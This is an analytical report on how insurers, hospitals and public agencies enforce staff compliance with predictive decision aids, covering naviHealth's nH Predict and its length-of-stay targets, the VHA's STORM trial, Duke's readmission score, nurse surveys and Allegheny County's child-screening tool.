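NaviHealth works for Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers cover about half of the people eligible for Medicare. The government pays the insurer a monthly sum for each member, however much care the member needs, so the insurer keeps more money when a nursing home stay is shorter. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay. Some of that care was wasteful, because nursing homes had long made money by keeping patients as long as possible.

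A naviHealth case manager enters the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities, including how much trouble he has eating with a spoon. The software finds similar people among about six million past patients and estimates the hours of therapy, the length of stay and a discharge date. Several former employees told STAT they found this helpful.

The estimate is based on how long similar patients stayed, which may differ from how long this patient needs to stay. Ziad Obermeyer pointed out to STAT that stays also depend on family support and on what people can afford. If a past patient went home early because her money ran out, her record lowers the estimate just as a quick recovery would. By 2023 naviHealth had published no study of the software's accuracy.

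UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account of each role. About 1,500 care coordinators, nurses and therapists whom STAT calls case managers, review continuing stays. They may approve more days but not refuse them. If a coordinator cannot tell whether Medicare's criteria cover further care, she refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, the physicians who make every denial. The company says that coordinators use nH Predict to plan discharges and help schedule reviews, and that medical directors apply Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict.

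Even on this account, the estimate influences when someone asks whether a patient should stay. In at least one case, it was also used as a reason to end coverage. In 2019, nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days. Two days before her insurer issued its denial, a naviHealth medical director cited that number to argue that she no longer qualified. The insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, when she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative".

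### From 3% to 1%

UnitedHealth's Optum division bought naviHealth in May 2020. Former employees told STAT that managers then started treating the estimated discharge date as a date to hit, and asked staff who repeatedly sought longer stays whether they needed retraining. In 2021, staff in at least two states complained that medical directors were ending coverage for patients staff had marked as not ready to leave. Two of these patients still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A naviHealth manager later told STAT that the company was not aware of these complaints and trains its medical directors to read the whole record.

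According to the internal documents, naviHealth expected case managers to keep stays within 3% of the estimated days for 2022, and within less than 1% for 2023. Walter's estimate of 16.6 days is older than either target, but it gives an idea of their size. For a stay of that length, 3% allows about 12 extra hours and 1% allows about 4.

The company applied the target to a case manager's patients as a group, so several short stays could offset a long one. One case manager had 27 patients. If each had an estimated stay of 16.6 days, their combined stays could exceed the estimates by 13.4 days under a 3% target, or 4.5 days under a 1% target. An association of nursing homes described a patient who needed antibiotics for 16 days past his estimated discharge. A patient like him on her list would use up the group's allowance under either target, unless other patients left early.

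A case manager can also miss a target this tight by chance. Suppose the estimates are right on average, individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of eight days, and she handles 400 such patients a year. Her total patient days will vary by about 160 from year to year through luck alone. The 3% target allows her 199 extra days and the 1% target allows 66. She would miss the first in about 11% of years and the second in about 34%, even if she never kept a patient too long. One remedy is a wider tolerance band.

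The change from 3% to 1% may nevertheless overstate how much harder the target became. The 2023 document counted "short stays", in which patients soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home, while the 2022 document did not mention them. For example, ten patients might each have an estimate of 10 days, and one might return to hospital after 2. If the 3% target excluded him, the other nine could use 92.7 days between them. If the 1% target included him, all ten could use 101 days, leaving 99 for the other nine, so the 1% target would be looser. The former case managers did find that the targets got narrower, so the 2022 figure may have counted short stays too.

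Former case managers said that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. NaviHealth fired one of them, the occupational therapist Amber Lynch, in spring 2023. She said she was fired for failing to meet performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing documents late.

Lynch and two other former case managers also said the company refused most of their requests to extend a stay. Lynch described a 78-year-old man recovering from knee surgery who could not manage the stairs at home. A manager told her to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down them sitting. Medicare's rules did not seem to her to support a longer stay, so the refusal may have been correct, even if the suggestion was unsafe.

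UnitedHealth told STAT that no tool or single performance goal determines a denial. A naviHealth spokesperson said that the 1% target was one of several performance measures, that supervisors looked into the reasons when someone missed it, and that no one applied it to an individual patient's care. Even if all of that is true, the target could still affect patients, because a case manager who knows she is judged partly on her total has a reason to think about it each time she considers asking for more days.

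### What the appeal figures measure

A patient who disagrees with a denial can appeal, first to an outside contractor or to the insurer, and eventually to a judge. Two figures about these appeals have circulated widely since patients sued UnitedHealth and Humana in late 2023. In its account of the UnitedHealth suit, Healthcare Dive reported that over 90% of appealed denials were overturned and that members appealed only 0.2% of denials. Many people now quote the first figure as a "90% error rate" for nH Predict.

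Neither figure is well supported. The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) against Humana takes its 0.2% from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, not Medicare Advantage plans. It alleges the 90% "upon information and belief", meaning that the plaintiffs believed it but did not yet have proof.

Better figures come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). It covers requests for nursing facility admission made to 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of the requests, patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those they reconsidered. For denials naviHealth issued, the reversal rate was 97%.

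Even a correct reversal rate doesn't show how many denials were wrong, because people choose which ones to appeal. Out of 100 denials at these insurers, patients appealed 18 and won about 17. The share of wrong denials could be anywhere from about 17%, if the other 82 were all justified, to 99%, if none were. It is presumably somewhere in between, since patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal but many sick people never do. The inspector general concluded that some patients had initially been refused necessary care, and the numbers don't support a stronger conclusion.

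They also concern decisions by people, not estimates by nH Predict. According to the company, naviHealth stopped running nH Predict for admission requests in May 2023, a year before the inspector general's data. In length-of-stay decisions, a denial can be wrong even when the estimate is close. If a patient needs 19 days and the estimate is 17, stopping payment on day 17 is a mistake. To measure the software's error rate, reviewers would need a random sample of all its estimates, including those that led to no denial.

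naviHealth could still have used appeals to detect bad estimates, much as a hospital can use overrides. But according to STAT's sources, managers treated appeals as a problem with their staff. One supervisor showed case managers that appeals had added tens of thousands of days to stays in early 2023, and Lynch said her supervisor told her, "Your appeals are high." The company said that, to improve its services, it asked patients why they had appealed.

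Winning an appeal did not always help a patient for long. A former case manager said that a supervisor told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won, so that the review could start again. Gary Bent, who was recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals in July 2022 and lost the third. He went home with a fever and was back in hospital the next day with bacterial meningitis. NaviHealth said that it may issue another denial if an obstacle to going home has gone or if it disagrees with the contractor's finding.

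### The federal rule and the Senate report

In April 2023 the agency that runs Medicare issued rules for Medicare Advantage that took effect in January 2024. As KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* explains, insurers must decide whether care is necessary "based on the circumstances of the specific individual" and may not use an algorithm that ignores those circumstances. A physician or another professional with suitable expertise must review a denial before the insurer issues it. The agency told STAT that insurers may use software to predict the length of a stay but may not end coverage on the prediction alone. UnitedHealthcare said that its practices already met the new requirements.

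These requirements apply to the decision to deny. A target for case managers affects their earlier choice between approving more days and referring the patient to a physician. An insurer could therefore review every denial carefully and individually while the target increased the number of patients referred for possible denial.

naviHealth may have loosened other controls under outside pressure. In November 2023, shortly before federal audits began, it told the staff who review admission requests to stop following strict internal limits on what they could approve. The company attributed this to a routine internal review. One employee said managers then asked staff to log their approvals for long-term nursing-home residents in a spreadsheet. A spokesperson said she knew nothing about the spreadsheet.

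The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a majority staff report on Medicare Advantage denials, *Refusal of Recovery*, in October 2024. *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Morbey and colleagues, 2026), filed in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, cites the report's finding that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. NaviHealth began managing this care for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019, so the timing fits the plaintiffs' argument that nH Predict was responsible. But UnitedHealth Group replies that the Senate staff also examined other tools, including one that approved requests automatically. The figures also end before the 1% target began, so they cannot show its effect.

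### The lawsuits in late 2026

The suit against UnitedHealth is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer stopped paying for his nursing home after about two and a half weeks, and his family paid until he died the following year. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the contract claims continue, which depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make its coverage decisions.

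The two sides then fought over documents. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on March 9, magistrate judge Shannon Elkins gave the plaintiffs much of what they wanted:

| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The software | How nH Predict works, its goals, who developed it, and whether they meant it to replace physicians' decisions | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
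| Staff incentives | Evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this care, from November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
| Money | Savings it expected on this care, and its reasons for buying naviHealth that relate to it | Its general value, revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Government inquiries into its use of AI, or its decisions, in this care | Internal investigations of its policies or of other AI tools |
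| Oversight | Its AI Review Board's work on nH Predict, and the members' names | Nothing in this category |

UnitedHealth had resisted producing care coordinators' incentive records, arguing that coordinators cannot deny care. Judge Elkins found the records directly relevant. She also wanted to see whether incentives, discipline and denials had changed when the company began using nH Predict, so the records go back to 2017. Hilton reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial documents* that the company received an extra month to comply.

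No court has yet decided whether nH Predict determined coverage. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of other members, and required both sides to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because on September 1 Elkins asked both sides to propose new deadlines (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). She also let UnitedHealth amend its answer to add a new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which protects prices filed with a regulator. One way the plaintiffs measure damages is by how much members overpaid for their plans, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026).

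Two Humana members filed their suit in Kentucky in December 2023, and it was still pending in autumn 2026, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. They allege that Humana worked with naviHealth to set the 1% target, but their complaint cites STAT's article as its source, so it adds no independent evidence that the target existed.

### Did high compliance cause the tightening?

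STAT's documents and interviews show that naviHealth reduced how far patients' stays could differ from the predicted length, while staff faced sanctions for exceeding the limit. The ratchet effect would produce this pattern, but so would a plan to cut costs.

The ratchet explains the change only if case managers were beating the 3% target in 2022 and managers tightened it for that reason. STAT reported no results for 2022. It did see a 2023 presentation in which case managers met the 1% target early in the year and exceeded it in the summer, but those results came too late to have caused the change.

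Cost-cutting explains the case without that assumption. Patrick Conway, who ran the Optum unit that oversaw naviHealth, reported with colleagues in 2022 that naviHealth saved an average of more than 20% per episode of care. STAT estimated that UnitedHealth saved several hundred million dollars a year. Savings on that scale gave managers a reason to tighten the target whether or not staff had met the old one. They may also have thought shorter stays were good for patients, since Conway argued that most people would rather recover at home. Compliance could still have influenced how far managers went, as few would set a 1% limit for staff who were running 10% over.

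The target could also have tightened without anyone changing the percentage, if nH Predict learned from stays that naviHealth had cut short. Suppose three similar patients need 10, 16 and 22 days, which gives an estimate of 16. If payment stops on day 16 and the third patient leaves, the average recorded stay falls to 14. If the next estimate is 14 and payment stops on day 14, the average falls again, to 12.7. This would be a reinforcing loop, in which complying with one estimate lowers the next. NaviHealth told STAT that its database includes other Medicare Advantage members, but gave too little detail to show whether this happened.

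The most useful evidence would be the monthly results for 2021 and 2022 and the memos in which managers proposed each target. The ratchet would be a good explanation if case managers were averaging 0.5% over the estimates when managers chose the 1% target, and managers gave that average as their reason in the memos. It would be a poor explanation if case managers were averaging 5% over and managers discussed only savings. To test for shrinking estimates, an investigator could enter the same patient's details into each year's version of the software.

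The March order should give the plaintiffs' lawyers many of the records on performance and savings, but not the data or source code. The lawyers may learn less about dismissals, because UnitedHealth's personnel files generally record only a code such as "involuntary" and managers keep their notes elsewhere.

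## Checking the links against evidence from hospitals and health systems

In 2018 the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for American military veterans, ran the strongest test so far of whether a threat raises compliance with a decision aid. naviHealth never ran such a test. The VHA threatened a randomly chosen half of its medical centres with closer oversight and left the other half alone, and the threat did not raise compliance.

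### The VHA's randomised threat

The decision aid was the Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation, or STORM. Every night it estimates how likely each patient with an opioid prescription is to have an overdose or a suicide-related event in the next year, using diagnoses, prescriptions and earlier overdoses from the patient's record. Clinicians see the estimates on a dashboard that sorts patients into four risk levels and lists the precautions staff have already taken. Few tools for predicting overdoses have had proper validation, as *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* points out, but the VHA did check this one. According to PSNet, a US government patient safety site, STORM's model identified nearly twice as many of the patients who later had an adverse event as earlier methods had.

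From March 2018 all 140 medical centres had to review every patient whom STORM put at "very high" risk, which at first meant about the top 1%. In a review, clinicians from several disciplines go through the patient's record and decide whether the patient needs anything more, such as a referral to a pain specialist or a supply of naloxone, which reverses an overdose. The notice went out in two versions, according to *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool* (Chinman, Gellad and colleagues, 2019). One contained only the requirement, while the other added that any centre that had done fewer than 97% of its reviews after six months would have to draw up an action plan and accept outside coaching and extra oversight from the national office.

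PEPReC, the VHA research centre behind the trial, had cited weak accountability in VHA policies as a reason to test the effect of consequences. The team's entry in the ISRCTN public trial register, *Evaluation of a Veterans Health Administration tool and policy* (2017), predicted that centres facing consequences would have fewer serious adverse events than the others.

Rogal, Chinman and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking implementation strategies in the randomized rollout*, surveyed the person responsible for the reviews at each centre and had both survey answers and completion rates for 89 centres. The median centre completed 71% of its reviews between July and September 2018. The median was 78% for centres without the threat and 71% for those with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups also went about the work in much the same way. Threatened centres used a median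 of 25 of 68 possible methods, such as training sessions or recruiting respected colleagues, and the others used a median of 23.

Among the threatened centres, 11% reached the 97% target itself, against 30% of the rest. The difference was statistically significant but fragile, because most centres would miss the target if they overlooked one patient. Any centre with 33 patients or fewer had to review all of them to reach 97%, and at least three quarters of the centres were that small. The median centre had 18 patients to review, and 17 out of 18 is only 94%. The percentages work out at about 5 centres against 13, so a handful of overlooked patients could have changed the result.

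The full evaluation is firmer evidence because it covers all 140 centres and runs until November 2019. In *Randomized Policy Evaluation of the Veterans Health Administration Stratification Tool*, Minegishi, Garrido and colleagues (2022) found that patients were significantly more likely to get a review at the centres that had received no threat, and found no relationship between the threat and serious adverse events or deaths. They called the findings unexpected, but still thought the policy as a whole had probably drawn clinicians' attention to the patients at highest risk.

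### Why the threat may have failed

Rogal and colleagues suggest several explanations. They may have measured too early, before centres had time to organise the reviews. This now looks weak, because the full evaluation ran for another year and still found no benefit from the threat. It is more plausible that the two notices were too similar, because the threat was only some extra text in a policy document, and the penalty it described was partly an offer of help.

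The VHA also has regional managers between its national office and its hospitals. They knew that the notice required extra oversight at only some of their centres, but some imposed their own oversight and action plans on every centre in the region. In those regions, both groups of centres in the trial faced a threat. This would shrink any effect towards zero, though it would not by itself explain why the threatened centres did worse.

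The last explanation is that the threat backfired. Rogal and colleagues suggest that the staff in charge may have taken "additional oversight" as a punishment, and that punishment motivates people less than reward does. Both analyses give some support to this explanation, but they draw on many of the same centres and the same reviews, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. It seems safer to conclude that a mild threat did not help than that it did harm.

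Interviews with staff suggest a more ordinary reason, lack of time. McCarthy, Chinman and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking the randomized rollout of a Veterans Affairs opioid risk management tool*, invited 78 people from 39 centres to describe what had helped and hindered the reviews. Lack of time was a problem almost everywhere, engaged leaders made the reviews easier, and the answers did not differ between threatened and unthreatened centres. If clinicians were skipping reviews because they were short of time, a threat would not have given them more, and an action plan would have added to their work.

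The threat also does not test the argument about blame, because that argument depends on clinicians facing consequences themselves. A nurse who overrides a sepsis alert, for example, risks being blamed if she is wrong. At the VHA the consequences fell on the centre, and a clinician who did not complete a review on time might never have heard of them.

Rogal and colleagues found that centres where pharmacists had given more one-to-one training on pain and opioids before the notice completed reviews at a rate about 40% higher, although keen centres may have asked for more training. Four of the 68 methods were also associated with higher completion, including regular monitoring with adjustments and meetings to share lessons. But three or four of 68 would pass the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance alone, so these results are weak evidence on which to base a policy.

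### The requirement worked without the threat

The second part of the VHA trial tested the review requirement separately from the threat. In February 2019 the VHA widened the "very high" category from the top 1% of patients to the top 5% at half of its centres, again chosen at random, and in August at the rest. It did not tell the centres, but more of their patients appeared on the dashboard with the label that made a review compulsory. In *Effect of a Predictive Analytics-Targeted Program in Patients on Opioids* (2022), Strombotne, Legler and colleagues used this change to compare 11,845 patients who had the label with 32,197 at similar risk who did not.

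Clinicians reviewed 29.8% of the labelled patients and 4.2% of the others. After adjustment for differences between patients, centres and months, labelled patients had about five times the odds of a review. A requirement alone therefore had a large effect on what staff did, but adding a threat brought no added benefit. Even so, more than two thirds of the newly labelled patients had no review during about four months of follow-up. The wider category strained clinicians' time at many centres, which fits what staff told McCarthy and colleagues.

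After statistical adjustment, the labelled patients also had 22% lower odds of death within about four months, but the researchers detected no change in overdoses, falls or the other adverse events they had set out to measure. The result on deaths deserves some caution because they added that outcome after the trial had started and treated it as exploratory. The unadjusted death rates were also almost the same, at 6.9% with the label and 6.7% without.

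The requirement may have been dangerous for one group. Auty, Barr and Frakt (2023), in *Effect of a Veterans Health Administration mandate to case review patients*, found that compulsory review raised the odds of death among patients in the same trial who had just been diagnosed with opioid use disorder. The odds were higher still for those whose clinicians stopped their opioids after the review. A completion rate would count a review as a success whether it harmed the patient or saved their life, so a manager who watched only that rate would have no reason to treat this group differently.

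All of these results concern a duty to review patients. Under STORM, clinicians must review a patient, much as nurses in Modesto must evaluate every alert under hospital policy, and a team that reviews a patient and changes nothing has fully complied. The trial cannot show whether a threat would make a clinician give a treatment she believes is wrong. She would have a stronger reason to refuse than a VHA team had to skip a review, but a threat against her personally might also put more pressure on her to comply.

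The trial also provides little evidence of how compliance affects enforcement. The evaluators had planned the move from the top 1% to the top 5% before any centre had reported a completion rate, so the target was not tightened in response to those rates.

### A readmission score at Duke

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina provides evidence on how success changes an organisation's behaviour. In November 2017 the hospital introduced a score from the records company Epic that estimates how likely a patient is to be readmitted soon after discharge. Each patient gets a number from 0 to 100 and a colour, and red is meant to prompt a more careful discharge plan. The hospital had a financial reason to reduce readmissions, because Medicare cuts payments to hospitals that have too many.

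When Sperber, Haas and colleagues studied the score for *Learning From the Adoption of a Readmission Clinical Decision Support Tool* (2026), many staff did not know it existed. The researchers held three workshops, each with five to ten people who help plan discharges, including case managers, therapists and junior doctors. Each group drew a diagram of what made people use the score or stop using it. The researchers merged the diagrams and went over the result with some participants and the chief medical officer who had introduced the score.

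The merged diagram has balancing loops driven by outside pressure. A high readmission rate brings a penalty, which leads the hospital to train staff and promote the score. If that works, readmissions fall, the penalty shrinks and the hospital loses interest. Scott Rockart, a co-author, said in Fuqua School of Business' *When Tech Tools Get Adopted or Ignored at Work*, "As you succeed, that issue becomes less pressing." Staff also described distractions such as turnover, the Covid-19 pandemic and a push to shorten hospital stays.

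The diagram also has reinforcing loops, in which staff who see that the score helps use it more and then see more benefit. The researchers thought these loops were weak at Duke, because readmissions are fairly rare and the team that discharges a patient often doesn't hear when he returns. Junior doctors said no one had shown them evidence that the score made a difference. Length of stay, by contrast, is visible to everyone on the ward, and efforts to shorten it can conflict with efforts to prevent readmissions.

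The researchers then turned the diagram into equations. The core of the model is a multiplication:

share of discharges in which staff use the score = share of staff trained × share of discharges in which trained staff look at it

readmissions avoided = that share × share of patients with a red alert × effectiveness of acting on it.

Suppose that 15 of every 100 discharged patients would normally be readmitted, and that red alerts identify exactly those 15. If 80% of staff have had the training and they look at the score half the time, 40% of the red alerts get attention. If attention always works, six patients avoid readmission and the rate falls from 15% to 9%. If Medicare's goal is 10%, the hospital no longer faces a penalty and loses its reason to train new staff. As trained people leave, fewer alerts get attention and the rate rises back towards 10%.

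Sperber and colleagues ran the model three times:

| Run | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong outside pressure | New staff get training within a month, 1% of staff leave each month, and alerts are never wrong | Readmissions fall quickly, then interest fades near Medicare's goal |
| Competing demands | As above, but the weight of other priorities rises from 1 to 5 | The hospital trains fewer staff, and readmissions fall less |
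| Visible benefit | As in the second run, but staff need to see 3.5 avoided readmissions a month to believe in the score, down from 100 | Readmissions fall below the goal and staff keep using the score, though the hospital has lost interest |

The researchers chose the model's settings to test whether its loops could produce what staff had described. They did not fit the model to data from Duke or anywhere else, leaving that for later work. The third run depends on making staff almost thirty times easier to convince. It shows that visible benefits could keep a tool in use after outside pressure ends, but not how visible those benefits would have to be in a real hospital.

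The workshops were also biased. The facilitators opened each one by presenting the declining use of the score as the problem, and people who have just been asked to explain a decline are unlikely to describe managers enforcing use more strictly. Participants described pressure in the form of training, encouragement and the hospital's stated priorities, and mentioned no penalties for staff who ignored a red score. The evidence from Duke therefore supports the idea that managers lose interest once a goal is near, but a hospital that had built penalties into its appraisals might take longer to ease the pressure.

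The model also gives Medicare a fixed goal. Medicare's actual formula compares each hospital with others, so the standard becomes harder to meet as other hospitals improve. A hospital could therefore cut its readmissions and still face a penalty, and its interest would fade more slowly than in the simulation.

Case managers in the workshops said that the red alert had at first prompted them to ask certain patients more questions, but that they came to know which patients those were and no longer needed the colour. They used the score less because they had learned from it, which runs against the worry that decision aids make people less skilled. A report that counted only how often staff opened the score would have shown falling compliance, and a manager might have responded by enforcing something that staff were already doing.

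### What nurses report

Neither the VHA nor Duke seems to have threatened to punish individual clinicians for disregarding the tool. The evidence of such threats comes mostly from nurses' own accounts, and a union campaigning on the subject has publicised much of it.

Melissa Beebe, the Sacramento nurse who drew blood in response to a sepsis alert she thought was wrong, believed the algorithm had not accounted for her patient's leukaemia. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the blood draw could have exposed him to infection and added to his costs. She said she felt "moral distress" at knowing the right thing to do and being unable to do it.

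Her account supports the link from enforcement to compliance more directly than any statistic, because she disagreed with the alert and explains why she followed it anyway. But it is one nurse's description of one patient, and her employer, UC Davis, disputes the rule she describes. If UC Davis is right, it would have had to convince nurses that they could refuse, because rewriting its policy would not have removed the pressure on her.

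Other nurses have described similar restrictions. In a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by the union National Nurses United, 24% said that AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were against patients' interests. Of those nurses, 31% said they were not allowed to override the AI, 34% said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor, and 17% said they could override it themselves. About 160 nurses, or 16% of those surveyed, had therefore disagreed with a system and could not overrule it alone. Some of them were describing staffing software, which is not a decision aid in the sense used here.

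The union has an interest in these results. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, describes it as one of the earliest and most forceful labour critics of the way hospitals have introduced AI, though it does not reject the technology altogether. It wants hospitals to employ more nurses and the law to set minimum staffing levels, and stories of software overruling nurses help that case. Nurses with a bad experience also have more reason to answer such a survey. For both reasons, 16% is a poor estimate for American nurses in general, though the 160 or so nurses may still have described their own workplaces accurately.

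The union surveyed its members again in early 2024 and received more than 2,300 responses. Firth's *Nurses Don't Trust Employers To Safely Implement AI Tools* reports that 60 per cent disagreed that they could trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. A nurse who distrusts her employer will probably expect blame for an override even where the policy allows it. The figure doesn't show how often employers actually blame anyone.

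The most detailed evidence on monitoring comes from Black Book Research's August 2026 survey of 202 nurses, which TechTarget covered. In the survey, 71% of nurses said that individual activities could be traced to a particular nurse, and 51% said that their employer used data from AI systems in performance reviews or coaching. Only 38% felt safe overriding AI. Just over half had changed the order of care or the timing of their notes to avoid a negative flag, and 49% used workarounds to reduce alerts.

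Nurses who change the timing of their notes to avoid a flag are doing much the same as the English rheumatologists did with disease scores. The notes become a less accurate record of what happened at the bedside, and they will mislead a manager who uses them to judge the tool or the staff. The survey suggests the manager may not notice, since 56% of nurses said that managers treat AI output as objective even when it lacks context. A third of the nurses also said they were less willing to report a near miss, meaning a mistake that could have harmed a patient but did not. If that is true, tracking leaves a hospital with less information about errors that have nothing to do with the tool.

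Black Book surveyed only 202 nurses, so even if it had picked them at random, each percentage could be off by about seven points either way. The questions also covered staffing algorithms and software that writes notes, so a nurse who reported feeling watched may not have meant by a decision aid. The percentages are also separate, so they don't show whether the nurses whose appraisals used the data were the ones using workarounds. Evidence that they were would be much stronger.

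Black Book Research also has interests of its own, though they differ from the union's. It describes itself in *Hidden Work and Shadow AI Are Driving Health System AI Pilots* as a market research and public opinion company that runs satisfaction surveys across the health technology industry. It wrote its earlier *Nurses Week Report* (2026) for hospital executives, software vendors and payers, among others. Such a company benefits when a survey reveals a problem its readers will want to understand. But it has no obvious reason to favour nurses over their employers, so its broad agreement with the union on overriding gives the union's account some support.

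Some hospitals give a more positive account. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston uses a model called Concern, which Columbia University researchers built from data on nurses' behaviour. Its inputs include how often nurses check on a patient and notes such as "seems off", and it treats extra attention as a sign that the patient is getting worse. Nurses were reluctant at first, and leaders assured them that the tool was meant to support their judgement. Patricia Dykes, a research director at the hospital, told the Wall Street Journal that early warning tools can increase nurses' autonomy. Her hospital's adoption of the tool may affect her view, but the model does draw on nurses' own judgement.

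Heavy enforcement could also spoil the Concern tool. Suppose a hospital required two extra checks on every patient whom the model scored as high risk. If the model counted those checks as signs of nurses' worry, compliance would keep the score high and the high score would trigger more checks, creating a reinforcing loop in the data. There is no sign that this has happened in Boston, where a high score prompts nurses to work out what is going on.

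### Sepsis and pneumonia measures

One clinician's compliance is harder to measure when treatment depends on several people. *It Takes Two to Make It Right* examines how nurses' responses to sepsis alerts affect whether physicians carry out the steps of sepsis care. If a nurse acts on an alert late, the physician may order antibiotics late and fail his own compliance measure. A hospital that enforced the measure only on physicians would then pressure people who could not fix the delay.

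Medicare's quality measures offer a longer record of enforced protocols, although they enforce standards of care rather than software output. The sepsis measure, SEP-1, began in 2015. A hospital passes for each patient only if staff complete every required step on time, including blood cultures, antibiotics and, for patients in shock, a set volume of fluid. Medicare first collected the results, then published them, and later decided to count them in a programme that adjusts hospitals' payments.

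The pressure rose in stages, as it did at naviHealth, but the ratchet is again a doubtful explanation. Hospitals were still failing the measure for a large share of patients when Medicare tied payment to it, so Medicare may have tightened enforcement because compliance was too low. SEP-1 also became more lenient at one point, when Medicare began to accept a smaller volume of fluid if the clinician records a reason such as kidney failure, the basis of Adam Hart's objection in Nevada.

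An older measure for pneumonia shows a fuller reversal. In the early 2000s Medicare judged hospitals on whether patients with pneumonia received antibiotics within eight hours of arriving, then shortened the limit to four. Emergency physicians objected that four hours was often too short to be sure of the diagnosis, and that they were giving antibiotics to patients who turned out not to have pneumonia. Medicare lengthened the limit to six hours and eventually dropped the measure.

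This balancing loop worked, though it took years. Compliance with the four-hour limit caused visible harm, because patients treated for pneumonia in the emergency department often had a different diagnosis by discharge. Researchers could count those patients and report the number to Medicare, a check that many decision aids lack.

### Which links have support

The evidence is uneven, and it is thinnest where the reinforcing loop needs it most:

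| Link | Evidence from health care | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement raises compliance | In the VHA trial, Strombotne and colleagues found reviews for 29.8% of labelled patients and 4.2% of others | Supported, for a duty to review |
| A threat raises compliance further | Rogal and colleagues found no gain and Minegishi and colleagues found fewer reviews | Contradicted, for a mild threat to a whole centre |
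| A personal threat makes clinicians comply against their judgement | Beebe's account and the union's survey | Plausible, but no one has measured the effect |
| Enforcement distorts records and hides errors | Black Book's poll, on workarounds and near misses | Weakly supported |
| Pressure fades once a goal is near | Sperber and colleagues, from workshops and an uncalibrated model | Supported by staff accounts only |
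| Visible harm reduces enforcement | Medicare's pneumonia measure | One clear instance |
| Relying on a tool weakens skill | Duke's case managers described learning from the score | Untested here, with one account pointing the other way |
| High compliance leads to stricter enforcement | None | Untested |

The VHA could probably test the last link with records it already holds. Some of its regional managers imposed their own oversight, and the national office could see every centre's completion rate on a dashboard. If those managers added oversight after their centres had come close to 97%, high compliance may have encouraged them to go further. If they added it after centres had fallen behind, they were correcting a shortfall.

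## Comparing child protection, public services, aviation and business

Some organisations outside health care have better records than hospitals of how staff used a decision aid and how managers responded. None of these records clearly shows high compliance leading to stricter enforcement, but American immigration detention comes close to a full feedback loop. Staff there kept overriding the tool, officials changed it to suit the staff, and the change then led staff to release fewer people.

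### A child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone reports that a child may be at risk, a call screener runs the tool, which searches county records on the people involved and gives a score from 1 to 20. A high score means the child is relatively likely to be taken into care. The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. In the early years, a score of 18 or more made an investigation "mandatory", although a supervisor could approve an exception.

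A software fault let researchers see whether staff followed the tool when it was wrong. In the tool's first year, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the screen sometimes showed a score that was too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared the displayed and corrected scores with staff decisions on 11,802 reports.

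Staff investigated 66% of the reports that the screen marked as mandatory, and 57% of those that it marked by mistake. They were more likely to override the tool when it was wrong, even without knowing about the fault. But 57% is well above the 45% of all reports that the county investigated. Part of the difference is probably justified, since a family wrongly given a score of 18 might have had a true score of 16. The rest may be families whom staff investigated because of the error.

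Staff did better when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The county then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other families investigated. This is good evidence that staff had chosen well, because the investigators who visit families never see the score.

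De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still open the underlying records and had learned to do the job without a score. They wondered whether people hired later would do as well. About five years after the launch, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors at the hotline for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). Four of the screeners had never worked there without the tool.

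Several staff felt pressure not to disagree with the tool too often. An internal analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode mandatory investigations. Nobody knew of an official limit, but staff thought they had crossed an unspoken one in some months. Some said they sometimes went along with a high score against their own judgement. One explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

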